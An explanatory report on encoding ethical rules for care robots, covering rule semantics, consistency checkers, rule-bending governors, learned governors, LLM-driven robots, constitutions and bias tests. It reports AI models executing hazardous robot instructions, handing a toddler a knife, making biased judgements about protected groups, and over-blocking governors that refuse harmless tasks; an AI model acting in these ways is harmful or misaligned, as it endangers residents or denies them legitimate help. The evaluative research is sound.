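Under the York reading, S2 would alert the nurse about every patient with a physical problem during a break in training. But it would also create a new fault when a patient stops early, gets encouragement and then completes the repetitions. C₂ would be true because the robot has already encouraged her, so the robot would ask how she wants to go on instead of showing the next exercise. Nesting suits conditions that narrow each other, as in rule S5 for mealtimes, where a clause about patients in REM sleep follows one about patients who are asleep. The York reading suits independent conditions, such as a sore knee. S2 contains both types, so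 neither reading handles every case correctly.

Moving the clause about physical problems to the front doesn't help under nesting, because the robot would then encourage only patients who were in pain. A better repair is to split the rule:

- If it is training time and the patient has a physical problem, suspend the session and alert the nurse.
- If it is training time, the patient is not exercising and has no physical problem, show the next exercise, with the first two hedge clauses as before.

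Without the words "has no physical problem" in the second rule, both rules would apply to the patient with the sore knee, and the robot would get orders both to suspend the session and to continue it.

The care home could make the same mistake with its queue. A first draft of the rule might read, "If there are open requests, serve the oldest, unless someone has waited more than 30 minutes, in which case serve that person, unless a resident has low glucose, in which case serve her first." Because the second "unless" is nested inside the first, low glucose counts only when someone has already waited more than 30 minutes. If nobody has, the woman in room 3 would have to wait her turn. Her medical need should have its own rule, and the rule about waiting should make an exception for it.

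### Checking the rules against each other

Rules that are individually sound can still contradict each other. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that searches rule sets for several kinds of fault. The tool treats a rule set R as L(R), the set of all possible histories in which the robot obeys every rule. A history is a list of events and sensor values with their times.

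A rule is in conflict if triggering it makes a violation unavoidable, either always or in some situations. It is redundant if removing it allows no new histories. For instance, a rule to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request adds nothing if other rules already make the robot open them within 20. The other two checks need input from people, who must write down behaviour they want to prevent (B) and behaviour they want to keep possible (G). The rules are insufficient if

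L(R) ∩ L(B) ≠ ∅,

which means that a robot can obey all of them and still do the unwanted thing. They are too restrictive if

L(R) ∩ L(G) = ∅,

because then no obedient robot can do what it is for.

Calinescu and colleagues use these checks to reveal a conflict between two rules for their home robot. One requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The other requires a call within four minutes if the robot finds the user on the floor, but if the user does not agree, it must not call for four minutes. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The robot must now call by the third minute but must not call before the fourth. Shortening the ban to one minute resolves the conflict.

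The rule about falls has a worse fault. It bans the robot from calling for help unless the user agrees, so the robot would never call for an unconscious user, who needs help most. The repaired rule bans the call only if the user is responsive and does not agree. To follow it, the robot needs a new ability to ask whether the user is okay and detect whether an answer comes, so the logical check led to a change in the robot as well as the rule.

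Feng and colleagues tried their tool in nine case studies with eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist and a doctor. The participants wrote 233 rules, and the tool found 62 issues, or roughly one for every four rules. The participants were working carefully, so a care home should expect its own first draft to contain issues too.

A diagnosis is useful only if the people who wrote the rules can understand it. Early versions of the tool listed every sensor value at every moment. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) removed more than 80% of these values by keeping only those relevant to the conflict. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer resolved example issues with both versions, and all four were faster with the new one. Four people are too few to measure the gain, and part of it came from a new autocomplete feature.

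The rehabilitation robot's rules went through similar checks with a different set of tools, called ASMETA. The team can state conditions that must always hold, such as that the robot is never told to open and close the same door at once, and test them on random inputs. Another check finds rules that can never take effect, such as a hedge clause about a cold room nested inside one about a warm room.

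These checks might not expose the problem with the sore knee. One combination of conditions does trigger the nurse clause in S2, so the clause isn't dead, and S2 doesn't contradict itself. A check for insufficiency would find the fault, but only if somebody had written down "the robot shows a new exercise to a patient with a physical problem" as something to prevent. Anyone who thought of that would probably have noticed the fault in the rule already.

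### The executable rules and their tests

De Sanctis and colleagues translate the rules into an abstract state machine, a mathematical model of a program that a computer can also execute. Each condition becomes an input that is true or false, and each obligation refers to something the robot can do. At every step, the machine clears the old obligations, evaluates all the rules together and outputs the obligations that now apply, with any delay or time limit. The program therefore has nearly the same structure as the written rules, which makes it easier to inspect for someone who knows the rules.

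The hardest judgements are made in setting the inputs, before the rule is applied. The machine receives "the patient has a physical problem" as true or false. The rule does not specify how the robot determines this, whether from a grimace, a question on its screen or the patient's own complaint.

The team interviewed four experts and revised the rules between interviews. The experts found the rules generally clear and correct, and suggested additions. One proposed a rule for patients who complain of tiredness while exercising. The robot now encourages these patients unless they prefer to exercise in silence.

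The experts disagreed about rule S3, which covers requests for a patient's medical data and forbids the robot from sharing the data without consent and authorisation. The team originally listed this restriction as protecting the patient's autonomy. One expert objected that asking for consent is a legal requirement and does not promote autonomy, while two others thought it does preserve autonomy. The team sided with the first expert. The robot behaves the same either way, because the list of principles is not part of the program. But the list would matter to someone who later wanted to relax the rule, because a legal duty is harder to relax than a preference for autonomy.

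All four experts were researchers in fields related to computer science who had published on SLEEC rules, and the team recruited them by convenience. They were well placed to find unclear wording and missing principles, but nurses, physiotherapists and patients might have been more likely to ask what happens to someone who finishes the exercises in pain.

The perfect score in the test with 750 random cases can't make up for this. The expected answers came from the same rules and nested semantics as the program, so the score shows that the program follows the rules but not whether the rules are right. For a patient with a sore knee who has completed the repetitions, the expected answer in such a test is to show the next exercise, and a robot that alerted the nurse would fail.

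Rule S1, which covers the start of a session, has a similar weakness. If a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask for permission to keep the door open. The published version adds an exception that if the robot has not asked for permission, it does nothing. Taken literally, this means the robot can never ask, because it must already have asked. The exception was probably meant for a robot that *has* asked and is waiting for an answer, and the mistake may be only in the printed table. But if the program contained the same mistake, it would still get full marks on a test whose expected answers were derived from the rule.

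To test the rules themselves, the team would need answers from people who had not seen them. Nurses could decide what the robot should do in a few hundred of the random situations. Wherever their answers differed from the program's, someone would have to work out whether the rule or the nurse was wrong.

### Other ways to write the rules

Several other notations can express the same rules, and they differ mainly in what they make easy to check.

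The York group uses tock-CSP, a notation for processes that exchange events, in which an event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. It suits rules with deadlines, and Getir Yaman and colleagues chose it because it can be used to check both the rules and a model of the robot's design. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, engineers had designed the home robot to finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The checker found a sequence of events in which the robot was fetching ingredients when the user fell, and called for help only after the four-minute limit. The engineers could correct this before building anything. However, this method looks for conflicts and redundancy by comparing rules two at a time, whereas the tool from Feng and colleagues examines the whole set. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and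 Cavalcanti, 2026) demonstrates the full sequence, from interviews to checking the design, on a robot that helps people get dressed.

Logic programming languages make it easy to work out which obligations follow from the current facts. Troquard and colleagues wrote the curtain rule in two of them, Prolog and Answer Set Programming, in a handful of lines. These languages treat a missing fact as false. If the camera fails and the program has no fact showing that the user is dressed, it treats the user as undressed and keeps the curtains closed, which errs on the side of caution. The same convention would be dangerous in a rule that shared medical data unless the patient had recorded a refusal, because the program would treat a lost record as permission.

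Datalog is a simpler relative of Prolog whose programs always finish, which is useful for a robot that has to decide by a deadline. In *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog*, Mirani uses Datalog to work out which obligations apply, as part of an extension to FRET, a NASA tool for writing requirements.

Context-oriented programming is closer to ordinary software. Programmers write variations of a behaviour as layers, which the program switches on and off as the situation changes. For the curtains, one layer would open them, another would refuse when the user is undressed, and a third would lift the refusal when the user is distressed. Programmers can easily see which layers are active and test each one with normal tools, but they need a separate analysis to prove that no combination of layers conflicts. The rules for the rehabilitation robot work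 a little like this, since each belongs to a scope such as training time or mealtime.

All these notations treat a condition as either true or false, so a tenth of a degree can decide whether a room is too warm. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes fuzzy logic instead, in which a statement can be partly true. This fits conditions like "highly distressed" better than a sharp limit does, but somebody then has to justify the whole scale, not just one threshold.

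## What happens in cases the rule authors did not foresee?

Rules cannot ensure that a robot behaves well in situations they do not describe, and even a rule that is almost always right can lead to a bad instruction in a rare case. Developers have tried to cover such cases with stored expert judgements, trained classifiers and large AI models. All of these make the robot less predictable than a plain list of rules does. This is a drawback because, as Rachman and colleagues point out, people can use a robot only if they can predict its behaviour.

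### Missing rules and missing exceptions

Suppose a resident in room 9 of the care home usually asks for water several times a day. Today she is ill and has asked for nothing since breakfast. No request is open and no sensor reading is out of range, so no rule applies, and the robot drives past her door all afternoon.

The resident in room 3 has low glucose again, so the rule sends the robot to her with a snack. This time she is too drowsy to swallow safely, and the robot could make her choke by following an otherwise sensible rule.

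De Sanctis and colleagues give a definition that fits room 9. Let Σ be the set of all situations, described only by their ethically relevant features, and θ(Σ) the situations in which the robot behaves acceptably. The enforcer cannot measure acceptability, so it goes by whether a rule applies. Call the set of situations in which no rule applies Q. De Sanctis and colleagues count all of Q as acceptable, but only on the assumption that the rules are complete for the people concerned and for the setting the authors had in mind. The rules are incomplete if

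Q ∖ θ(Σ) ≠ ∅,

which means that in at least one situation no rule applies and the robot still behaves unacceptably.

Incomplete rules can lead the robot into the ethics-disregarding region, where it can no longer put things right. The rules may omit an ethical principle or leave one of the robot's functions unconstrained. In room 9, no rule protects the welfare of someone who asks for nothing. If the home later gave the robot an arm that could open doors, no rule would constrain the arm.

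Room 3 does not fit this definition of Q because a rule applies. The enforcer treats the low reading as a problem the rule can fix, sends the snack and moves on. The rule lacks a hedge clause for drowsy residents, but the enforcer cannot distinguish a rule with a missing exception from one that is working properly.

Writing more rules helps only up to a point. Twenty yes-or-no conditions combine in just over a million (2²⁰) ways. Most combinations need no rule of their own, but somebody has to work out which ones do. *Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* (2025) raises the same objection to safety rules in temporal logic, which require developers to list every dangerous condition in advance. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) cites an estimate that adapting a driverless car's rule book to local ethics takes nearly 200 rules, ranked in several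 ways.

Arkin's governor blocked any use of lethal force that no rule permitted. Applying the same default to all of the robot's actions would not help the resident in room 9, because the robot is already doing nothing for her.

### Governors that bend the rules

People who work under rules sometimes break one on purpose to improve the welfare of one or more of the people affected. Management researchers call this pro-social rule bending. *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023) describes an ethical governor that does the same in a simulated home.

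The robot follows an elderly resident who lives alone. It records the resident's daily activities, which can reveal cognitive problems. The resident tells it not to follow them into the bathroom. Bathroom visits last 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The robot can stay outside, go in, or leave to charge its battery.

The governor checks each option against three written rules, one of which bans the robot from a room until the resident lifts the ban. It also scores the option for the resident's autonomy and wellbeing and for the robot's availability. It then looks up the three most similar cases in a store of expert judgements, which an experienced elder-care practitioner had validated. A forbidden option gets a high score only if the expert judgements favour it and it fits the robot's "character". In this experiment, the character consisted of three numbers, 9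 out of 10 for wellbeing and 3 each for autonomy and availability.

The research team compared this rule-bending robot with one that followed the rules strictly and a utilitarian one that added up the scores. When the resident came out after the usual 10 minutes, all three behaved well. When the resident did not come out, the strict robot stayed outside, the utilitarian robot went in only after a long delay, and the rule-bending robot went in after about 15 minutes. In another case, where the battery was almost empty, the utilitarian robot left as soon as it needed to charge, while the rule-bending robot stayed as long as it could, charged, and came back to check on the resident.

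The rule-bending robot did worse than both others when the resident stayed in the bathroom for 20 minutes and was fine, because it went in against the resident's wishes for no benefit. This mistake is hard to separate from the earlier success because, at the fifteenth minute, a resident who has collapsed and one taking a long bath look the same from outside the door. A robot that goes in for one also goes in for the other. If visit lengths follow a bell curve, about 16% last more than 15 minutes, so the robot would walk in on a healthy resident roughly once in every six visits.

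The comparison also favours bending the rules, because the team deliberately gave the strict robot imperfect rules, with no time limit on the ban. Adding "unless the resident has been inside for 15 minutes" would have produced the same rescue. A better exception would have the robot knock and ask first, but none of the robots in the simulation had that option.

Unlike hedge clauses, stored cases can provide an answer for combinations nobody wrote down. The governor can use similar visits to decide about a 17-minute visit by a resident in poor health. In room 3, this works only if drowsiness is among the features the governor compares. Otherwise the nearest cases all involve residents with low glucose who could eat, and the governor advises bringing the snack. The lookup also has no minimum similarity, so the governor takes a vote among the three closest cases however much they differ from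 the current situation. An easy improvement would be to set a maximum distance beyond which the robot calls a member of staff.

### Tuning a governor by character

Ethical expectations differ between homes, and Ramanayake and Nallur wanted a robot that a home could adjust without writing a new set of rules. They made the character adjustable, with one number each for autonomy, wellbeing and willingness to take risks. When an expert judgement favours breaking a rule, the character limits what this may cost. Suppose the expert was trying to promote wellbeing, and the home has set a preference of C, from 1 to 10, for autonomy. The governor rejects the action if its autonomy score is below

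(C − 10) / 10.

The limit is −0.1 when the preference is 9 and −0.7 when it is 3. The governor also gives a score of −0.7 for disobeying the resident.

They tested four characters on a simulated resident who keeps confirming a medication reminder but never takes the medicine. The robot can remind the resident again, record the missed dose for a routine review, or alert a care worker immediately. A written rule requires the alert. An elder-care practitioner with over ten years' experience supplied the stored judgements, and two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). The last column gives the average of their ratings for all four robots:

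| Importance of the medicine | Doses already missed | Autonomy first, cautious | Autonomy first, takes risks | Moderate | Wellbeing first, takes risks | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | none | keeps reminding | reminds, then records | reminds, then records | reminds, then alerts | 3.8 |
| low | two | keeps reminding | reminds, then records | keeps reminding | alerts | 3.3 |
| medium | none | reminds, then alerts | reminds, then alerts | reminds, then alerts | alerts | 4.1 |
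| medium | two | alerts | alerts | alerts | alerts | 4.3 |
| high | none or two | alerts | alerts | alerts | alerts | 4.7 |

When a missed dose was dangerous, character made no difference because the expert judgements agreed with the rule. Reassuringly, this means a home can't tune its robot to ignore missed insulin.

Only one of the 48 ratings was below 3. It went to the moderate robot, which kept reminding a resident who had already missed two doses of a minor medicine. The governor had rejected recording the missed dose because this would reduce wellbeing too much, and rejected calling a care worker because this would reduce autonomy too much. Each rejection was reasonable, but together they left only the least useful behaviour, another reminder, which the robot repeated until the simulation ended.

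The ratings averaged 4.5 in the cases where all four robots followed the reporting rule and 3.7 in those where character mattered. Two ethicists are too few to support firm conclusions, and they rated each robot knowing its character, so their scores partly measure consistency with that character. In the fourth row, one ethicist gave the two autonomy-first robots only a 3 for alerting a care worker, because the ethicist expected such robots to put autonomy first even against the expert's opinion.

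Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that their governor is less predictable than one that only follows rules. To predict what it will do, a manager needs to know the rules, the stored cases, the character numbers and how it measures similarity. Adding a case can also change the governor's decisions in similar situations. But the governor logs which cases led to each decision, so staff who disagree with a decision can find and correct the case that caused it.

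### A governor trained on examples

A trained classifier gives an answer for any sentence, including those its developers never thought of. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, built a governor for a robot arm around DistilBERT, a small language model. They trained it on the commonsense part of a dataset called ETHICS, which contains short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. For each task description, the model gives a probability p that the task is unethical. The governor converts this to a risk score,

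R = 0.6·p + 0.2·(1 − max(p, 1 − p)) + 0.2·V,

where the middle term measures the model's uncertainty and V is the variance of the two probabilities, p and 1 − p. If R is below a threshold τ, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe pose. The pair chose the weights by experiment and do not give a value for τ.

The last two terms look like a precaution for doubtful cases, but they have no effect on which tasks the governor can separate. With only two probabilities, the sample variance is V = 2(p − ½)², and the formula simplifies to

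R = 0.1 + 0.4p + 0.4p² when p ≤ ½,
R = 0.3 + 0.4p² when p ≥ ½.

Both expressions rise with p, so any threshold on R is equivalent to a threshold on p alone. For example, a τ of 0.4 would block any task to which the model assigned at least a 50% probability of being unethical.

On examples held back from training, the results were:

| | Governor accepts | Governor blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable task | 1,173 | 324 |
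| Unethical task | 419 | 866 |

The governor's decisions were correct about 73% of the time. It accepted 33% of the unethical tasks and blocked 22% of the acceptable ones. These error rates don't fit Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut's description of it as a conservative safety filter, which would block acceptable tasks more often than it accepted unethical ones. At the same blocking rate, if a care robot attempted 200 harmless deliveries a day, the governor would block about 43 of them.

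The governor also gave many wrong answers with high confidence. During training, its loss, a measure of error that heavily penalises confident mistakes, fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training examples but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on the held-back examples. A model that answered "50%" every time would score ln 2, or about 0.69. The pair recognise this as overfitting, meaning that the model had memorised its examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. This is a serious weakness because a learned governor is meant to handle new cases.

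Better training or a stronger model could raise the governor's accuracy, but it would still score each task from a description alone, without data from the robot's sensors. "Bring a snack to room 3" gets the same score whether the resident is awake or too drowsy to swallow. The pair intended the governor as a layer above the physical safety controllers and plan to add vision later.

Other systems produce graded scores without training. *ff4ERA* (2025) presents a fuzzy-logic method that scores a care robot's ethical risks from sensor data and expert estimates. The weights and confidence values set by experts influenced the scores most when the developers varied the inputs. Those experts still have to foresee which risks matter.

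### Robots run by large models

Large AI models have the general knowledge that DistilBERT lacks, and many can also process images of the scene. In principle, they could recognise a drowsy resident without a rule about drowsiness, but it is less certain that they would use that information when choosing an action.

RoboHarm, a test that the evaluation group Robocurve published in September 2026, gave three models control of real robot arms. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that each model received five hazardous instructions 20 times, for 300 trials. The tasks included stabbing a baby doll and putting a power bank in water. The models refused on safety grounds only 22 times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 made 20 of these refusals, by refusing the doll task every time. It refused none of its other 80 trials and completed 34 of them.

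OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the other two refusals and completed 60 of its 100 trials. The third model, Ai2's MolmoAct2, turns images and instructions directly into movements and cannot refuse in words. It completed only six trials, mostly because it was clumsy. Its low completion rate is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, and a more skilful version could do more damage.

Several instructions did not name the danger. One told the robot to pour two containers into the same cup, and only the containers' labels showed that this was dangerous. A governor that reads task descriptions would have little evidence of the danger in such cases. Fable refused the one task whose wording was openly violent, which fits this explanation, but Astra carried out the same task 17 times.

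RoboHarm is a small test, with one wording for each instruction. Its stabbing task used a doll instead of a person, and the surviving records do not fully establish that every appliance was switched on or what every container held. The results are good evidence that a model's refusals are unreliable as a robot's only safeguard, but they do not show how often a care robot would receive such instructions.

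In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written hypotheticals, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The team designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the failure rate in real homes would differ.

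The gap between the two versions is the more useful finding. A model can contain the rule that toddlers should not have knives and still fail to detect that it is handing one to a toddler. An extra written rule would not correct that. The gap also makes text-only tests, such as the one by Bajrami and colleagues, less reassuring about robots that must interpret the scene themselves.

### Written constitutions

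A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers put at the start of a model's instructions. The model interprets the rules, so nobody has to translate them into sensor conditions. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, used AI models at Google DeepMind to write such lists:

1. An image model adds a hazard to a photograph of a real home or office, such as a small child next to the robot.
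2. A language model invents good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones.
3. Software combines the rules from many scenes. In the most successful version, it adds a rule only if the list does not already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict.
4. A language model invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule to handle it, and repeats this until it finds no more.

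The last step automates the search for hedge clauses. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm, so it can perform the surgery.

The team tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation, and compared the answers with human judgements. Amending one generated constitution raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best result was 84.3%, which was higher than with human-written constitutions or no constitution but still meant disagreement on about one question in six. The team generated its data with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, and current models would probably agree with people more often.

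The constitutions came entirely from the edited photographs, but they also improved answers to questions based on hospital injury reports. This is direct evidence that written rules can help in situations other than the ones they came from, if a capable model interprets them.

The drawback is that the rules leave more to the model's judgment. After ten rounds of amendment, they tended to be general and wordy. One generated constitution includes the line "I should avoid actions that could cause harm, distress, or confusion to humans." This covers the drowsy resident in room 3, but it could also apply to waking her for lunch, and a reader can't tell from the text what the model will do. Longer, more specific constitutions held up better when the team told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while short ones depend more on the model's own inclination to do good.

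Broad prohibitions can also stop useful work. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025), researchers added Asimov's first law to the prompts of models that controlled a robot's physical contact with people. This reduced harm but also kept the robots from learning helpful tasks that need force, such as helping a resident out of a chair.

### Guardrails that write a check for each scene

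When a constitution is in the prompt, the model that plans the robot's actions must also apply the constitution. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction against the constitution, but they did not build one. RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), separates planning from checking and uses a language model to write the check but not to carry it out.

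RoboGuard's trusted model receives a description of the robot, a list of general rules such as "do not harm humans", and the robot's current map of its surroundings. For each rule i it writes a formula φᵢ in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold at each step of a plan. RoboGuard joins these into a single specification,

φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ,

and an ordinary program checks the planner's proposed actions against it. In the care home, if the map showed a resident lying on the floor of corridor B, the trusted model could write

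G ¬enter(corridor B),

where G means "at every step". The program would then reject any plan that went through corridor B, and would give the same answer however often it checked that plan.

This keeps most of the predictability of written rules, because an inspector can read the formula and the check of the plan is exact. The translation is uncertain, because the trusted model might overlook the resident or write a formula that blocks every route to room 3. The formula also depends on the accuracy of the map, and the camera might mistake the resident for a pile of laundry.

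### What the care home could use

For the care home, the safest arrangement seems to be a written list of rules plus a model that can stop an action or call the nurse but cannot allow anything the rules forbid. Someone who read the rules would still know what the module will never approve, though not exactly when the robot will stop and ask for help.

In room 3, such a model could detect that the resident is drowsy, hold back the snack and call the nurse. Once the home knows about this exception, it should also write it as a hedge clause so that the robot no longer depends on the model to handle it.

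Room 9 needs a different check because nobody has proposed an action there. The model would have to review the whole situation at regular intervals, for example by comparing each resident's day with their usual one. If it detected that someone was unusually quiet, it could alert the nurse to look in. The same check would work for the closed bathroom door, where the robot could call for help without breaking its promise to stay outside.

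Residents may experience these calls as surveillance, and Ramanayake and Nallur's governor treats a report to a care worker as just as harmful to autonomy as disobedience. The calls also take up the nurse's time. The DistilBERT governor's error rate would mean 43 needless interruptions a day, and she would probably start to ignore the robot. The home would need to test any model on its own residents' routines, with the robot's real cameras and microphones, before relying on its alarms.

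## How can one biased decision be told from a legitimate one?

A biased decision and a legitimate one differ in their reasons, which an observer usually can't see. A decision is biased if it treats someone worse because of a protected attribute or a proxy for one, without a legitimate reason. Protected attributes are personal characteristics, such as disability or ethnicity, that do not justify worse treatment. A module can look for bias by checking what information the planner used, comparing the planner's reasons with a written list, or repeating the decision for an imaginary person who differs only in the attribute. Each test gives wrong answers in some ordinary cases. Combining the last two tests seems most promising, but nobody appears to have tried this on a robot.

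### What counts as discrimination

Directive 2000/43/EC, the European Union's law against racial and ethnic discrimination, defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage. Such a rule or practice is still lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The definition of direct discrimination contains no such exception. According to the directive's recitals, the ban covers healthcare and services, so it would probably apply to a care home.

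The UK's Equality Act 2010 defines indirect discrimination similarly, with "proportionate" in place of "appropriate and necessary". Whoever uses the practice must show that it is justified, so a care home would need evidence for its reasons.

The queue that puts residents with strong accents last is indirect discrimination if those residents share an ethnic origin. The home could cite a legitimate aim, which is to keep the robot from bringing the wrong thing after mishearing a request. But delaying a request doesn't make it clearer, so the delay is not an appropriate way to achieve that aim. It is not necessary either, since the robot could ask, "Did you say water?"

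Giving priority to the resident with low glucose passes every step. The priority protects her health, food raises her glucose, no milder measure would work as fast, and the others wait only a few minutes longer. Arguably it needs no justification, because residents with low and normal glucose are not in comparable situations.

*Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) distinguishes individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar individuals, from group fairness, which requires similar treatment for different groups. Individual fairness is the natural standard for a single decision, but it leaves open which similarities matter. John Rawls's difference principle, which accepts inequalities that bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, suggests one answer. Rawls intended it for the institutions of a society, but applied to the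 drinks round, it would favour the resident with low glucose.

Equal treatment can be unfair too. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that fairness sometimes requires telling groups apart. A parallel EU directive on disability, age, religion and sexual orientation refers to employers' duty to take appropriate measures for disabled people disadvantaged by a neutral practice. The directive covers work, but the same idea applies to residents.

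Two more cases from the care home involve disability. The robot drives at half speed near a resident in a wheelchair because she cannot step aside. This is legitimate, even though it treats a disabled person differently. At every door, the robot also announces the delivery by voice and drives on if nobody answers within 20 seconds, so a deaf resident keeps missing her water. Treating everybody alike is biased in its effect here, because silence works as a proxy for deafness.

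### Evidence that robots make biased decisions

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested two language models on 16 robot tasks, such as judging how far to trust a co-worker or how close to stand to someone. They used a common method for robots, in which the model completes a written instruction i and the robot picks the option l with the highest probability:

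l* = argmax p(l | i).

Only the description of the person changed between instructions, such as "a blind person" or "a German person". When the robot had to choose between two people, the team averaged the results over both orders, in case the model favoured whoever was mentioned first.

GPT-3.5 assigned a probability above 0.7 to "low trust" for people described as "mute" or "gypsy". Mistral 7B assigned a probability of at least 0.7 to "high security risk" for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people. Both models also tended to give low rescue priority to socially dominant groups, including white and able-bodied people.

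These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the instructions gave them little information besides the attribute. The experiment is good evidence that a model may use a protected attribute when given one. It doesn't show how often a robot with a camera and a list of requests would do so.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, also gave the model a map. A simulated robot had to take a confidential document about staff leave to one of two personnel officers, Tom (25, Asian) or Mary (55, American), whose offices were equally far away. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 consistently chose Mary, which would have left her with all the work. The officers differed in name, age, gender and origin, so the result does not show which of these mattered. Their labels, HR_1 and HR_2, could also explain part of the effect.

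Newer models may discriminate less on such cues. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage from four models, changing only the person's name. The only consistent effect was a small one in hiring, at most 0.31 standard deviations of the models' run-to-run variation, where names that suggested white men scored lowest. The study involved no robots, and three of the four models came from one company.

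Bias can also enter before the planner chooses anything, as with the care home's speech recogniser. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which social robots' person detectors were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) describes a navigation method that kept robots further from women than from men for no good reason. *Exploring fairness in service robotics* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of robots built for American English but used in a low-income Indian setting. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) warns that humanoids with biased perception may pay less attention to some people or misunderstand them more often.

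### A ban on protected attributes

The simplest test is to check whether the planner's inputs include ethnicity or disability. If they do, the module flags the decision. The check takes almost no time, and an inspector can easily repeat it. It would have caught every case in the experiment by Azeem and colleagues, where the instruction included the attribute.

Liu and colleagues tried a softer version, in which software randomly alters the attribute before the model receives it. A number ε controls the amount of noise, and changing the true attribute changes the probability of any given altered value by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1 this factor is about 1.1, so the altered value reveals almost nothing about the true one, while with ε = 3 it is about 20. As ε fell, the models divided the work between Tom and Mary more evenly. However, the guarantee assumes that the other inputs are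 independent of the attribute.

Protected attributes are often missing from a system's inputs, and a ban on using them then misses proxies. Londoño and colleagues describe a lending system that had no data on ethnicity but learned that people from certain postcodes were likely to default, and those postcodes may correspond to racial origin. They also warn that a robot trained on recordings of people walking can infer gender from their paths, even if a human viewer couldn't. The care-home planner receives a confidence score but no information about accents, so its biased queue does not violate the ban.

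Extending the ban to proxies causes the opposite error of blocking legitimate decisions. A low glucose reading is a fairly good proxy for diabetes, which may count as a disability. If the module banned the use of that reading, the woman in room 3 would lose her priority. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem for clinical tasks, which may need the information that their method hides. Even the narrow ban flags the slower driving, because the robot has to detect the wheelchair. Yet it allows the voice announcement, which uses no information about disability.

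### A list of permitted reasons

The module can instead list the reasons that justify a difference in treatment, together with the evidence each one needs. For the care home, the list might begin like this:

| Reason | Evidence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Low glucose | sensor reading from the last ten minutes | serve this resident first |
| Long wait | time of the request | serve before newer requests |
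| Wheelchair nearby | detection within two metres | drive at half speed |
| Unclear request | low confidence score | ask the resident to repeat it |

If a resident gets worse treatment and no entry covers it, the module flags the decision. The last column applies the directive's requirement that a difference be "necessary", since a reason permits only the difference it calls for. An unclear request justifies asking a question but not moving the resident down the queue, so the module flags the accent case without any information about accents. Londoño and colleagues similarly distinguish "explainable" discrimination, which has an objective justification, from "unexplainable" discrimination.

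The result depends on who writes the list. A developer might reasonably write "unclear request: serve later" to keep the robot from wasting trips. The module would then approve the biased queue every day, with a real measurement as evidence. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues see the same risk in robot safety standards, which private companies or small groups often write without considering people with disabilities or people from other cultures. The home should at least show a draft of the list to the residents who wait longest.

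A listed reason can also be true without having caused the decision. Suppose the planner puts a resident last because of the confidence score, but that resident also has the newest request. The module finds that the newest request is a permitted reason and passes the decision. It could catch this only if the planner reported which inputs changed the result, which depends partly on what the robot records.

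The deaf resident gets no help from the list, because the robot treats her like everybody else and there is no difference to justify.

### The swap test

Let D(x, a) be the robot's decision about a person with protected attribute a and other information x. The swap test runs the planner again with a different attribute, a′, and asks whether

D(x, a) = D(x, a′).

If the decision changes, the attribute influenced it. Azeem and colleagues' experiment was in effect a large set of swap tests.

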